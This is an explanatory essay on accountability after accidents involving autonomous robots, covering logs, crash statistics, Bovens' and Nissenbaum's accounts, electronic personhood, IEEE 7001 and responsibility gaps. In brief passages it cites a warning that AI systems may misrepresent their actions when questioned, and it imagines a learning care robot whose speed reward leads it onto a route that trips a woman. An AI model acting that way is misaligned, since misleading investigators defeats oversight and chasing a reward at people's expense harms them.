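# Accountability of Autonomous Robots after Accidents

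## How robots decide, and what an accident leaves behind

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and selects its own movements without a person commanding each one. The term covers factory arms, warehouse carts, robotaxis, pavement delivery robots and the care robots that some developers want to place in private homes. When such a machine injures someone, several parties may owe an explanation: the maker, the company that runs the robot, the person supervising it, and perhaps a technician who was assisting it remotely. Accountability means that a party must explain and justify its conduct to others, who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. How far that is possible depends on what people can find out after the accident, which depends on how the robot works and what traces it leaves.

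*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical accident. An elderly woman lives alone with a robot that fetches drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and should call for help if she falls. A neighbour finds her collapsed on the floor. The paramedics find the robot wandering around, apparently aimlessly, and it seems that no alarm went out. The robot may have knocked her down, or she may have fallen for another reason and the robot failed to call for help. Her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn which happened, and the manufacturer might not be able to find out.

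### From sensing to movement

The robot in that story runs a loop that engineers summarise as sense, decide, act, and repeats it many times a second. Its cameras, laser scanner, microphones and contact switches provide raw readings. Software uses these to estimate where the robot is in the flat, what is in front of it, how far away that thing is, and whether it is a cushion or a person. A planning program then picks an action, such as carrying on, stopping, steering round or calling for help, and lower-level software converts the choice into motor currents.

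A collision can start at any point in this loop. A laser scanner that sweeps a flat plane 30 centimetres above the floor may miss a person lying there. The software may label a clear camera image of the person as a rug. Or the robot may recognise the person but be unable to stop in time. Suppose it moves at 0.8 metres per second, needs 0.3 seconds to process its readings and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It travels 0.24 metres before it starts braking and another 0.32 metres while braking (speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration), for a total of 0.56 metres. If the software orders a stop only when an obstacle is closer than half a metre, the robot will hit a person lying in its path even though every part is in working order.

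That half-metre threshold is a rule. In a rule-based controller, a programmer specifies in advance what the robot does: if the scanner reports an obstacle within 0.5 metres, set the wheel speed to zero; if a person on the floor does not move for thirty seconds, ring the emergency contact. After an accident, an engineer can read the rules, feed in the recorded readings and find which rule took effect, or that no rule covered the case. This becomes laborious with thousands of interacting rules, but the engineer can still read them.

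A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data. It is typically a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A training program tunes these numbers over many examples until the outputs are close to those the developers want. Nobody writes a specific rule for people lying on floors. If the training images showed plenty of people standing and sitting but hardly any lying half under a blanket, the network might give the woman a score of 0.3 for "person" when the software needs 0.5 to order a stop. An engineer with the same network and the same image can usually reproduce that score. It is much harder to determine why the network produced it, because the numbers inside do not correspond to reasons a person could read. The developers made the choices that mattered earlier, when they decided what data to collect and which tests to run.

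Many robots combine the two designs, using a learned part to recognise objects and written rules to determine when to brake. The failure may then lie in how the two parts work together. In the example, the network produced the score of 0.3, but a person chose 0.5 as the score that triggers a stop.

### Driving automation and the people behind it

Most of the cases that investigators have examined happened on roads, where they must also establish how much of the driving the machine was doing. SAE, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which separates Level 2 systems from those at Levels 3 to 5. At Level 2, called partial driving automation, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver must stay fully engaged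 and watch the road. Systems at Levels 3 to 5, called automated driving systems, aim to do all the driving under set conditions with no driver involved. Robotaxis operate at Level 4.

The automation level describes the system in use at the time, so the same model of car can be classed as both driverless and driver-assisted. This happened with Tesla's Cybercab within two months of its first public rides in Austin. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*, which relays the trade site Electrek, reports that four crashes happened in driverless service and four while a test driver was supposed to be supervising an active driver-assistance system.

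A car with an empty driver's seat may still get help from people elsewhere. In remote assistance, staff at a distance answer the robot's questions or give it guidance, for instance on how to get past a blocked lane. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that its staff only make recommendations, which the driving system can accept or reject. It described one exception, a tool for moving a stuck vehicle forward at up to 2 mph, which it said it had not used outside training. In remote driving, the operator controls the car directly. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, also drawing on Electrek, counts five collisions among Tesla's 36 robotaxi incident reports in which a remote operator had taken control before the impact. An investigator of such a crash needs the operator's commands and whatever the operator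 could see on the screen. If the car had remote assistance instead, the investigator needs the advice staff gave and how the driving system responded to it.

### What remains afterwards

In *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield (2019) tells an earlier version of the care-robot story in which doctors find bruises on the woman's legs, consistent with the robot running into them. The bruises are good evidence of contact, but they do not show whether the robot knocked her over or bumped into her after she fainted. Physical traces such as bruises or dents in the casing also do not show what the software had detected.

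Witnesses can often supply the order of events. The neighbour and the paramedics arrived too late to do so, but even someone who watches the whole event sees only movement and has to infer what caused it. Video has the same limit. In footage from an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, a customer pushes a humanoid robot, which then walks towards him and makes what look like kicks until staff step in. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme*, a Romanian press report from 2026, lists three explanations consistent with the footage: the robot's programming, sensors that responded to the push, or a person controlling it remotely. Interviews with those who maintained and ran the robot can narrow the choice, as can the company's documents, and Winfield and colleagues count both among an investigator's normal material.

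A robot's log is a time-stamped file of readings, detections and commands that bystanders cannot see. An entry of "path clear" at 14:03:07 shows what the software computed at that moment, but the software may have been wrong. The log contains only what the designers chose to store, and a robot with a small memory may overwrite the crucial minutes if it keeps running after the accident. For road vehicles, NHTSA notes that automated driving systems tend to have relatively advanced recording, while many Level 2 systems can store little about whether the automation was engaged or how the crash unfolded. This is a problem because disputes about Level 2 crashes are often over whether the human or the system was steering.

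Connected robots also send data to the maker's servers, where a copy survives a fire or a wrecked circuit board. The server may hold things the robot never stored, such as its exchanges with remote staff. But the maker then holds the evidence about its own product. On 26 October 2026 a delivery robot run by Starship Technologies entered a crossing in Tallinn against a red light, and up to nine bus passengers suffered injuries, by the bus company's count, when their driver braked hard. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in an online register of robot incidents, reports the bus company's allegation that the robot left before the police came. Starship answered that its telemetry, the data the robot transmits, placed the robot at a safe spot beside the road for several minutes. Starship also attributed the misread signal to night-time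 lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals. All of this may be correct, but the register links no document from a regulator or court that an outsider could use to check it.

Investigators also need to know which software the robot was running. Makers update robots remotely, and a retrained network may correctly handle an image that the previous version got wrong. With the exact version, engineers can replay the recorded readings and see whether the failure recurs. If they have only the version number, they know which software to request but cannot run the replay. Even if the failure recurs, the replay does not explain how the maker's tests missed the fault. Outsiders may not even have the version number, because NHTSA lets companies request confidentiality for three fields of its public crash data: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within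 its intended operating conditions, and the narrative of the crash. Tesla had the narratives withheld for the four Cybercab crashes with a test driver, so, as UA.News points out, the public data is not enough to determine who was at fault.

### How many accidents are known

Nobody has a reliable total of robot accidents. According to Winfield and colleagues, Robert Williams, who died at a Ford casting plant in January 1979, is believed to be the first person killed by a robot in an industrial accident. Their 2020 search of accident records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, found 43 robot accidents since 1984, 29 of them fatal. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US research agency, had found 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. A Finnish study covered 25 severe accidents from 1989 to 2006.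 Three were fatal, and only about a fifth happened while the machine was running undisturbed. For surgical robots, US regulators collected 10,624 reports between 2000 and 2013, including 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths, over more than 1.75 million procedures. This works out to roughly one reported death per 12,000 procedures, a rate that can be calculated because the number of procedures is known, which is unusual for robots.

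NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* gives a later count of 41 deaths for 1992 to 2017, twenty fewer than the earlier count even though the period is two years longer. The two counts must therefore differ in their sources or in which deaths they include as robot-related. Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges* reports that in the newer count a robot struck the worker in 78% of cases, often during maintenance, and stationary robots accounted for 83%. Counting these deaths is difficult partly because injury records have no standard codes for robots, as NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* notes.

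*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest set of injury claims. Without such codes, the researchers searched an insurance database for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "AGV" (automated guided vehicle). Three reviewers read each of the 2,399 hits and kept 1,076. Of these, 937 involved robots on a fixed base and only 64 involved mobile ones. Each claim came with a narrative of one to three sentences, and in 55% of cases the reviewers could not tell whether the robot stood in a cage. The "robot-related" category is much wider than harm from something a robot did. In 202 claims the robot had no power at the time, and the overexertion cases, a fifth of the total, include workers who strained themselves lifting robot parts.

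Claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the twenty years, which the researchers tentatively link to better safety standards. They could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee counts, and the database leaves out most very large employers. Some injured workers also never file a claim. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the jobs that robots are meant to take over, cites studies estimating that administrative databases miss up to 70% of occupational injuries.

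A legal duty to report accidents helps researchers find them. Since January 2015, employers under federal OSHA have had to report every work-related amputation, eye loss or hospital admission within 24 hours, according to OSHA's summary of the scheme. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) used these reports in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* to identify 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022, more than the 2020 search found over three and a half decades. Mobile robots caused 23 of these accidents, which resulted in 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet.

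Road vehicles have the fullest records. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, counts 1,493 separate crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in vehicles whose automated driving system was engaged in the 30 seconds before the crash. In about 60% of the crashes with the system engaged, the automated vehicle was standing still. In 446 rear-end collisions, it was the vehicle in front 97% of the time. The crash total therefore does not measure software errors, although a stationary car can still contribute to a crash by stopping in a bad place.

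NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so its data cannot be used to calculate crash rates or measure risk. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) puts Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County at 69 in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 by early October 2026, but the company was adding cars during that time. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) cites an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Experts told the Los Angeles Times that current data reflect limited operating conditions. For Level 2 cars, even the raw count is unreliable, because a maker whose cars transmit crash data automatically will report more crashes than one that learns of them from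 customers.

Accident data are weakest for the newest robots. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* cites an analyst who estimates that the United States has about 5,000 delivery robots and says they work mostly without incident, though the article also mentions collisions with trucks and trains. His judgement is hard to test because cities are still working out what data operators must share, according to Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*. For humanoids, *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) assembled 126 events from 48 research publications, 15 industrial demonstration reports and 63 online videos. Such a collection can help to identify the warning signs that precede an accident, but it cannot be used to estimate how often accidents occur, since half of it consists of events that somebody happened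 to film and post. Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, describes a humanoid that accidentally kicked a child at a martial-arts show in China, an accident that also became known through a video posted online.

### Three questions

Because the totals are so poor, most of what people learn about robot accidents has to come from examining single cases. Winfield and colleagues adopt the three questions that investigators in other industries use to organise this work: what happened, why it happened, and what must change to prevent it from happening again.

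To establish what happened to the woman on the floor, investigators need a timeline showing when she fell, whether and when the robot touched her, what data its sensors delivered, and whether it tried to place a call. To understand why it happened, they look beyond the flat for weaknesses in how the whole system was designed and run. They might trace a missed detection to the training images, and from there to a test plan that never included a person lying down. The necessary changes could then include a second scanner near the floor, or an alarm that goes out whenever the woman fails to answer the robot, so that help no longer depends on the robot recognising a fall.

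## What it means to give an account

A complete timeline of the care-robot accident would show how the woman came to be on the floor, but nobody would yet have answered for it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, which has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, which can question the actor and pass judgement, after which the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or even a journalist. Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, was studying whether European Union officials were accountable to anyone, but *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) notes that writers on AI also widely rely on his definition.

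Under this definition, an actor that is free to stay silent is not accountable. The woman's family depend on the manufacturer's goodwill, so the manufacturer is not accountable until someone with the power to demand answers steps in. A press statement does not qualify as an account either, because it is addressed to the public and no particular forum can question it. Starship's public reply about the red light in Tallinn was such a statement, whatever the company may have told the police.

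Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens thinks that the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from volunteering information, although the forum need not impose one. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen obtain redress without being able to formally punish anyone, and because a forum may also approve of what it hears. Consequences include damage to a reputation and penalties that another body imposes on the forum's advice. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, agrees that there is no accountability without sanctions, but mentions a narrower view in which accountability includes only sanctions for refusing to answer or answering badly. The narrower view has a practical advantage after a robot accident, because a body could penalise a company for withholding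 a log without having any power to decide who pays for the injury.

### One accident, six concepts

In everyday speech, calling someone "accountable" can mean that they caused the harm, deserve blame, owe money or have been open about what happened. Some of these can be true of someone and others not after a single accident, such as when a delivery robot in a hospital turns a corner and knocks over a visitor, who breaks a wrist.

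A cleaner had parked a linen trolley in the marked trolley bay at the corner, where it hid the visitor from the robot's scanner. Her action was one of the causes of the injury, but she did nothing wrong and nobody has any reason to question her. That same morning, a technician had signed the brake inspection sheet without looking at the brakes. He is morally responsible for the lapse, but the brakes worked perfectly, so it played no part in the accident. No one ever finds out, and he never has to explain himself.

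Suppose the law makes a hospital pay for any injury its robots cause, even when the hospital is not at fault. Its insurer pays within a week and asks no questions, so the hospital meets its liability without having to explain the accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that focusing only on who must pay compensation leaves out much of what responsibility involves.

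The manufacturer publishes the robot's design files and its full log. Any engineer can use them to find out what made the robot turn when it did, so the robot is transparent to engineers, but the manufacturer has no duty to answer their questions. Bovens distinguishes transparency from accountability because openness can give a forum information to work with but does not ensure that a forum exists. The robot itself displays the message "turning to avoid trolley". This explanation may well be true, but the visitor has no way to take the matter further.

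The head of robot operations is held accountable when the hospital's safety committee summons her. She must show how her department checks its machines and answer the committee's questions, and the committee could withdraw her permission to run them. It meets in private and finds her system of checks reasonable. She has given an account even though she did not cause the injury, did nothing wrong and pays nobody. Accountability is not entirely separate from explanation, though, since she could not have accounted for her conduct without explaining it, at least to the committee.

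Her case also shows that answering for something does not mean accepting blame for it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) puts the request for reasons first and holds that blame becomes appropriate only if the person can offer neither a justification nor an excuse. This order is useful after a robot accident, when investigators have to question many people before anyone knows whether any of them did something wrong.

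### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that the spread of computers was eroding accountability. She ties accountability more closely to blame than Bovens does. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), she follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in regarding people as accountable when they step forward to answer for harm they are to blame for. Anything that makes blame hard to assign therefore damages accountability too. Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) restate the four barriers to accountability she identified.

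She called one of them the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say which of them is responsible. The care robot's missed detection could involve the scanner's supplier, the people who labelled the training images, the team that set the threshold and the firm that installed the robot in the flat. Each could sincerely point to somebody else's part.

Another barrier is the habit of treating software errors, or "bugs", as unavoidable and nobody's fault. Some errors do survive careful testing, so the excuse is sometimes valid, but it sounds the same when the testing was poor. Starship's explanation in Tallinn leaves open whether the company should have tested its robots near illuminated advertisements. Learned controllers make the excuse easier to use. *Follow the Norm* (2026) lists errors from probabilistic outputs and skewed training data among the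 obstacles to AI accountability. Such errors are hard to trace to a particular line of code.

People can also blame the computer itself, as if it were a moral actor. "The robot decided to keep going" may accurately summarize a log, but giving a grieving family that answer ends the inquiry too early. Nissenbaum's remaining barrier is ownership without liability, where companies claim ownership rights over their software but disclaim responsibility for the harm it does.

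Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac 25*, a teaching case from the University of Texas, applies the four barriers to a radiotherapy machine whose software faults contributed to massive radiation overdoses in the 1980s. Better records would help with some of the barriers more than others. Investigators can use a log and a history of software versions to find whose component failed, which reduces the problem of many hands, and they can use test reports to judge whether a bug was foreseeable. Removing a disclaimer from a contract, however, takes a legislature or a court rather than better records.

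### Could the robot answer for itself?

Blaming the computer would not be a mistake if the computer could give an account of its actions. The argument that it cannot is that anyone giving an account must know their reasons for acting, answer further questions truthfully, and be open to consequences. A robot that lacks any of these cannot be accountable, and robots lack at least the last.

Requiring actors to know their reasons is too strict to be fair. People misremember why they acted and sometimes invent reasons afterwards. Bovens accepts organisations as actors, even though a company's managers reconstruct its reasons from minutes and emails. At most, an actor can be required to have a reliable way of finding out its reasons. A rule-based robot that logs which rule took effect may do better here than a tired driver, but a learned controller does worse. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017)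 point out in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that such a system may weigh a million features, so any explanation short enough for a person to follow will leave out most of them.

For Bovens, the actor must also justify its conduct, and even the rule-based robot does not do this. Its statement that "the obstacle was more than half a metre away" explains why it kept moving but does not justify treating half a metre as a safe distance. If anyone compared that distance with the alternatives, it was the programmer or her employer.

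Kun warns of AI systems that misrepresent what they are and what they are doing when someone questions them. People also lie to forums, which respond by checking testimony against other evidence and punishing those who mislead them. Checking works on machines too, but punishment can work only if a machine can face consequences.

A robot can face consequences in the sense that an operator can switch it off, retrain it or scrap it, and nothing in Bovens's definition requires the actor to mind. Kun's model of the process suggests that this is not enough, because it separates the sanction from any later update to the AI system. The threat of a sanction gives an actor a reason to turn up, answer carefully and accept the judgment, while an update changes how the system will behave next time. Retraining is an update, and the prospect of it did not make the robot answer more carefully or drive more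 slowly round the corner. A company does not feel a fine either, but the people who run it anticipate fines and change what the company does.

Some robots also change their conduct by learning from penalties during training. But the developers set those penalties and can remove them, so the forum would still have to direct its judgment at the developers. For the robots in today's accident records, this seems enough to answer a defender of machine accountability who cites such learning.

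The argument does not show that a machine could never be accountable. A separate argument would be needed for a machine that owned property, foresaw what a forum might do to it and acted on that forecast.

### Electronic persons

In February 2017, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* asked the European Commission to study six ways of dealing with damage caused by robots, most of them forms of insurance or compensation fund. The last was to create, "in the long run", a special legal status that would make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" with a duty to make good any damage they cause. But the resolution also stated that responsibility must, at least at the present stage, lie with a human. It passed by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary of the vote.

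Experts opposed the idea in an open letter to the Commission in April 2018. MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018) reported that over 150 experts from 14 EU countries had signed the letter, and RENFORCE Blog (2018) put the number of EU signatories at 257 by 8 June. Euronews (2018) quotes the letter as calling the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". The signatories thought that Parliament had overestimated what robots can do, and The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* reports their complaint that Parliament understood only superficially how robots learn. They feared that manufacturers would escape responsibility. They also objected to the legal models for such a status. If the law treated a robot like a natural person, the robot might acquire human rights, which the signatories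 considered contrary to the European Convention on Human Rights. UP' Magazine reports their argument that if the law treated a robot like a company, natural persons would have to represent and direct it.

The objection about rights is easier to answer than the one about representation, because a legislature could let a robot own a fund and defend a lawsuit without granting it any other rights. But if a court summoned an electronic person, a human would have to appear on its behalf, and the court could have summoned that human directly. The money would also come from people. Another option in the same resolution would have limited the liability of makers, owners and users who paid into a compensation fund, so an injured person might have been compensated without anyone explaining what happened. Parliament later moved away from electronic personhood. Its October 2020 resolution on civil liability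 for AI proposed a regulation whose preamble says that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

### The robot as witness

In a 2020 article on AI and responsibility, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh assumes that only humans can be responsible agents and argues that people affected by a decision may demand reasons for it. On this relational view, people who use AI need to be able to explain what it did because they owe the injured person an answer. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) agrees that accountability cannot be a quality of an agent in isolation. Treating a robot as answerable, however, does not give it a reason to answer, and it may draw attention away from the people who have one. This is a problem for a bolder relational view, on which a robot becomes answerable once people treat it that way.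 *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) warns that people may come to see a system that explains itself as blameworthy, which could obscure the responsibility of the humans involved.

A more modest reply is that the robot cannot be a party to the proceedings but can serve as a witness, or as an instrument that people read. Winfield and Jirotka (2017) take this approach in *The case for an ethical black box*, which proposes a recorder for robots as an essential part of establishing accountability. Kun likewise has the forum question a responsible party about an AI system. Such a witness need not fear consequences or justify anything, but it must be reliable, and others must be able to test what it provides.

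Either of two hypothetical care robots might have been in the flat when the woman fell. The first keeps a perfect log of every sensor reading, score and motor command, but has no voice or screen. The second stores nothing, but can talk fluently about anything it has done.

The neighbour who finds the woman learns nothing from the silent robot, but the talking robot tells her at once that it saw the fall, tried to ring for help and could not connect. That is valuable if it is true. An investigator who arrives the next day can question the talking robot at length and may get consistent answers, but she has no record to check them against. Researchers can test whether a machine's explanations are faithful only if they have other evidence of what it computed. With the silent robot's log, the investigator can see whether a call went out and pursue questions that nobody anticipated, such as whether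 the robot had been passing closer to the woman's chair every day for a month.

The log is more useful than the talking robot's conversation for an inquiry after an accident, because an engineer could later write a program that turns the log into plain sentences, but nobody could recover a log from the conversation. Even a perfect log contains no justification, though. It would record the detection threshold of 0.5, but not why the company thought that figure safe in a frail woman's home.

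### Different accounts for different forums

The neighbour and the investigator need different things from a robot, and the technical standard IEEE 7001-2021, *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021), starts from this difference. It was published by IEEE, an international engineering association, and covers both physical robots and software such as medical diagnosis systems. According to IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the standard sets five levels of transparency for each group of people with a stake in the system. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft from a few months before publication. The draft distinguishes users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. It defines transparency as a transfer of honest information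 from the system or its designers, relevant to the causes of an action and in a form the recipient can understand.

The levels for accident investigators are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3. The middle column follows the draft's wording for robots, and the right column applies each level to the woman on the floor.

| Level | What the draft requires | What an investigator of the fall would gain |
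|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Only physical traces and witnesses |
| 1 | A device that captures the situation around the robot before and during an accident, and allows playback | Footage of the woman and the robot |
| 2 | A log, stamped with date and time, of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs | Scanner distances, spoken orders and wheel movements in sequence |
| 3 | A log that follows an existing open or industry standard and also covers high-level decisions | Entries such as "carry on" or "call for help", in a known format |
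| 4 | The reasons for those high-level decisions, also in the log | The score of 0.3 that fell short of the threshold |
| 5 | Tools from the designers that help investigators visualise the log | A replay of the robot's readings and decisions on one timeline |

In 2021, Winfield and colleagues considered level 2 technically easy, though few robots had it. Level 3 was harder because there was no general logging standard for robots. Level 4 requires access to the inside of the control system, and a neural network may contain nothing that a person would call a reason.

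The levels for users start with a manual, followed by an interactive simulation, a function that answers "why did you just do that?" and another that answers "what would you do if...?". The draft leaves level 5 undefined, and the levels are not cumulative, so a robot could have the "why" function without a simulation. Bystanders need less. At level 1, the robot must identify itself to them as a machine. Certifiers need evidence of how the designers tested the system and, at higher levels, the source code and the origin of the training data. The drafters argued over whether a system should supply raw information or an explanation, since an explanation is the system's own interpretation and can introduce errors.

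A robot complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group. A care robot with a good manual and no recorder would comply, though an investigator could learn almost nothing from it. For this reason, Winfield and colleagues say that simply claiming compliance is misleading, and they want makers to state the level for each group. In their example, an invented company plans a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals and chooses level 3 for investigators. It considers level 4 unnecessary because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. By the same reasoning, a care robot with a learned controller should have at least level 4.

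The company also chooses level 4 for lawyers and expert witnesses. Level 4 concerns the company's conduct more than the robot's. The company keeps complete audit trails of its quality management, ethical risk assessment and internal oversight. In the care-robot case, a court would look to such records to learn who set the threshold at 0.5 and what test results that person had seen.

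## When no human decision-maker is clearly responsible

Suppose the company's records show that the engineer who set the threshold at 0.5 had good test results, had asked for extra tests with people lying down, and had explained her choice to her manager. The robot still ran into the woman. Suppose also that everyone else the family's lawyer questions worked with similar care. The robot has then caused harm, but no human seems to meet the usual conditions for being responsible for it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and they have disagreed for two decades about whether such gaps occur.

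### The argument from learning machines

The term comes from a programmer turned philosopher, Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. His argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have control over it and can foresee how it will behave.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine lack this control and foresight for some of its actions.
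3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible for those actions.

A robot that keeps learning after delivery can behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users could have predicted. Imagine a care robot that scores itself higher the faster it brings a woman her drink. Over a month it settles on a route close to her chair, and one evening she stretches out a leg and trips over the robot. The engineers tested it as it left the factory, when it kept a metre away from furniture. They knew it would look for faster routes, but neither they nor the family could have known it would find this one in this flat. In a rule-based robot, somebody would have written down the minimum distance, and an investigator could ask that person about it.

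Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his argument as a matter of degree, so that the less people can control or intervene in a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. On that reading, the engineers might keep some responsibility even though they could not predict the route.

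Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, use the theory of machine learning to examine how much a robot's makers can foresee. The theory sets limits on what anyone can infer about a trained system from a finite number of examples. A standard statistical rule illustrates these limits. If a robot passes n independent tests without a failure, its makers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3 divided by n. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be almost 3 in 1,000, and even this bound applies only to situations like those in the tests. The makers can therefore estimate how often the robot will fail, but not when or where. Much of the dispute about responsibility gaps is over whether that kind of foresight is enough to hold them responsible.

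### Weapons and the wish to punish

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about war. He imagines an AI-directed aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have signalled their surrender. The aircraft is working properly and has calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who did not determine the system's choices and may have warned the military that it could attack the wrong targets. Blaming the commander also seems unfair, because the more autonomous the weapon is, the less the commander's orders determine what it attacks. Nobody can punish the aircraft either, since it cannot suffer.

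Sparrow also assumes, as Matthias need not, that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He infers that using autonomous weapons is wrong and recommends the abstention that Matthias thought unrealistic. His conclusion is harder to apply to robotaxis or care robots. Armies use weapons to kill, and they plausibly owe the dead a person who answers for the choice of target. A robotaxi company exposes the public to a risk of accidents, as bus companies do, and most people accept some such risk without demanding that someone be blamed for every injury.

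In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, John Danaher (2016) starts from the claim that when an agent causes serious harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment. As robots take over more work, they will cause more of the harm. People will then want to punish the robots or those who made and used them, but robots are not fit subjects for punishment and the humans will often not deserve it. Even full payment from an insurer to the victim's family might not satisfy this wish. Danaher worries that the public will turn on scapegoats or lose confidence in the law, though he notes that opponents of retributive punishment may see an opportunity.

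His argument depends on a claim about how people react to accidents. If a driver has an unforeseeable heart attack and hits a pedestrian, many people grieve without wanting to punish anyone, and they might come to see some robot accidents in the same way. But they know about the heart attack because a doctor can confirm it. A family told only that "the system behaved unexpectedly" has no comparable reason to stop looking for someone to blame.

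### Four gaps, and what records can do about them

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this debate treats several problems as one. They distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. They reject both the view that the problem is an illusion and the hope that a single new law or technical tool will solve it.

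A culpability gap exists when harm has occurred and nobody deserves blame or punishment for it, because nobody intended it, knew about it or could have prevented it. Matthias, Sparrow and Danaher describe this kind of gap. Better records can show that an apparent gap is not real. For example, if a tester warned in an email that the robot did not recognise people under blankets, whoever ignored the email may be culpable. But if the records are complete and show that everybody acted reasonably, they confirm that nobody is to blame, and more logging would not change that.

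The gap in moral accountability is that people who use or build a system may be unable to tell those it affects why it acted as it did, and may even stop asking. Records can narrow this gap considerably. With a log and the tools to read it, the care company could tell the woman's daughter what the robot detected and did, though not always why its network scored her mother as it did.

Public accountability means accountability to citizens through institutions such as courts, regulators and parliaments. When a public body acts on the output of a system that its own officials do not understand, it cannot explain its decisions to citizens. Records, however complete, help only if these institutions can obtain them from the company that holds them and have staff who can interpret them.

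Active responsibility is the duty of designers, managers and users to foresee and prevent harm. A gap arises when they do not know they have this duty, lack the means to carry it out or have no motive to do so. Reading a robot's recorder after an accident cannot prevent the injury that has already happened. Records of near misses are more useful because a safety team can read them before anyone gets hurt. But a recorder is not enough by itself, because somebody also has to have the job of reading the records and the authority to stop the robots.

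Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose "meaningful human control" as a remedy. This roughly means that a system should respond to the reasons that matter to the people concerned, and that at least one person involved in its design or use should understand what it can do and accept responsibility for it. The second condition would have to be met before the accident, when a company that cannot name such a person can still fix the problem.

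### Objections to the argument

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich disputes the claim that humans lack control over the harm autonomous weapons cause. A commander who sends out such a weapon does not steer it, but she can control whether the harm happens, just as she can when she gives orders to human soldiers, who make their own decisions. Commanding others can make a person morally responsible for what they do.

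Himmelreich's argument that a decision to deploy a system can count as control over the harm it causes works best when one person gives one order. At a robotaxi company, someone decides to open the service in a city, but nobody orders a particular journey past a particular school. The argument could also apply too widely. A maker of kitchen knives could prevent every stabbing with its knives by closing the factory, but few people would call that control over stabbings. The argument therefore needs to take foresight into account. The more precisely a manager knows what kind of harm a system is likely to cause, the more reasonable it is to treat her decision to deploy it as control over that harm.

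Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) questions the assumption that responsibility has a fixed set of conditions. In his view, holding someone responsible is a flexible practice. We can demand answers from people who do not deserve punishment, and we correct the behaviour of children and animals, though we do not regard them as full moral agents. He suggests that we could extend parts of this practice to machines. David Gunkel (2017) sorts responses to responsibility gaps into updated versions of the view that machines are mere tools, attempts to make machines moral, and schemes that share responsibility between humans and machines. Tigard's proposal is closest to the last of these.

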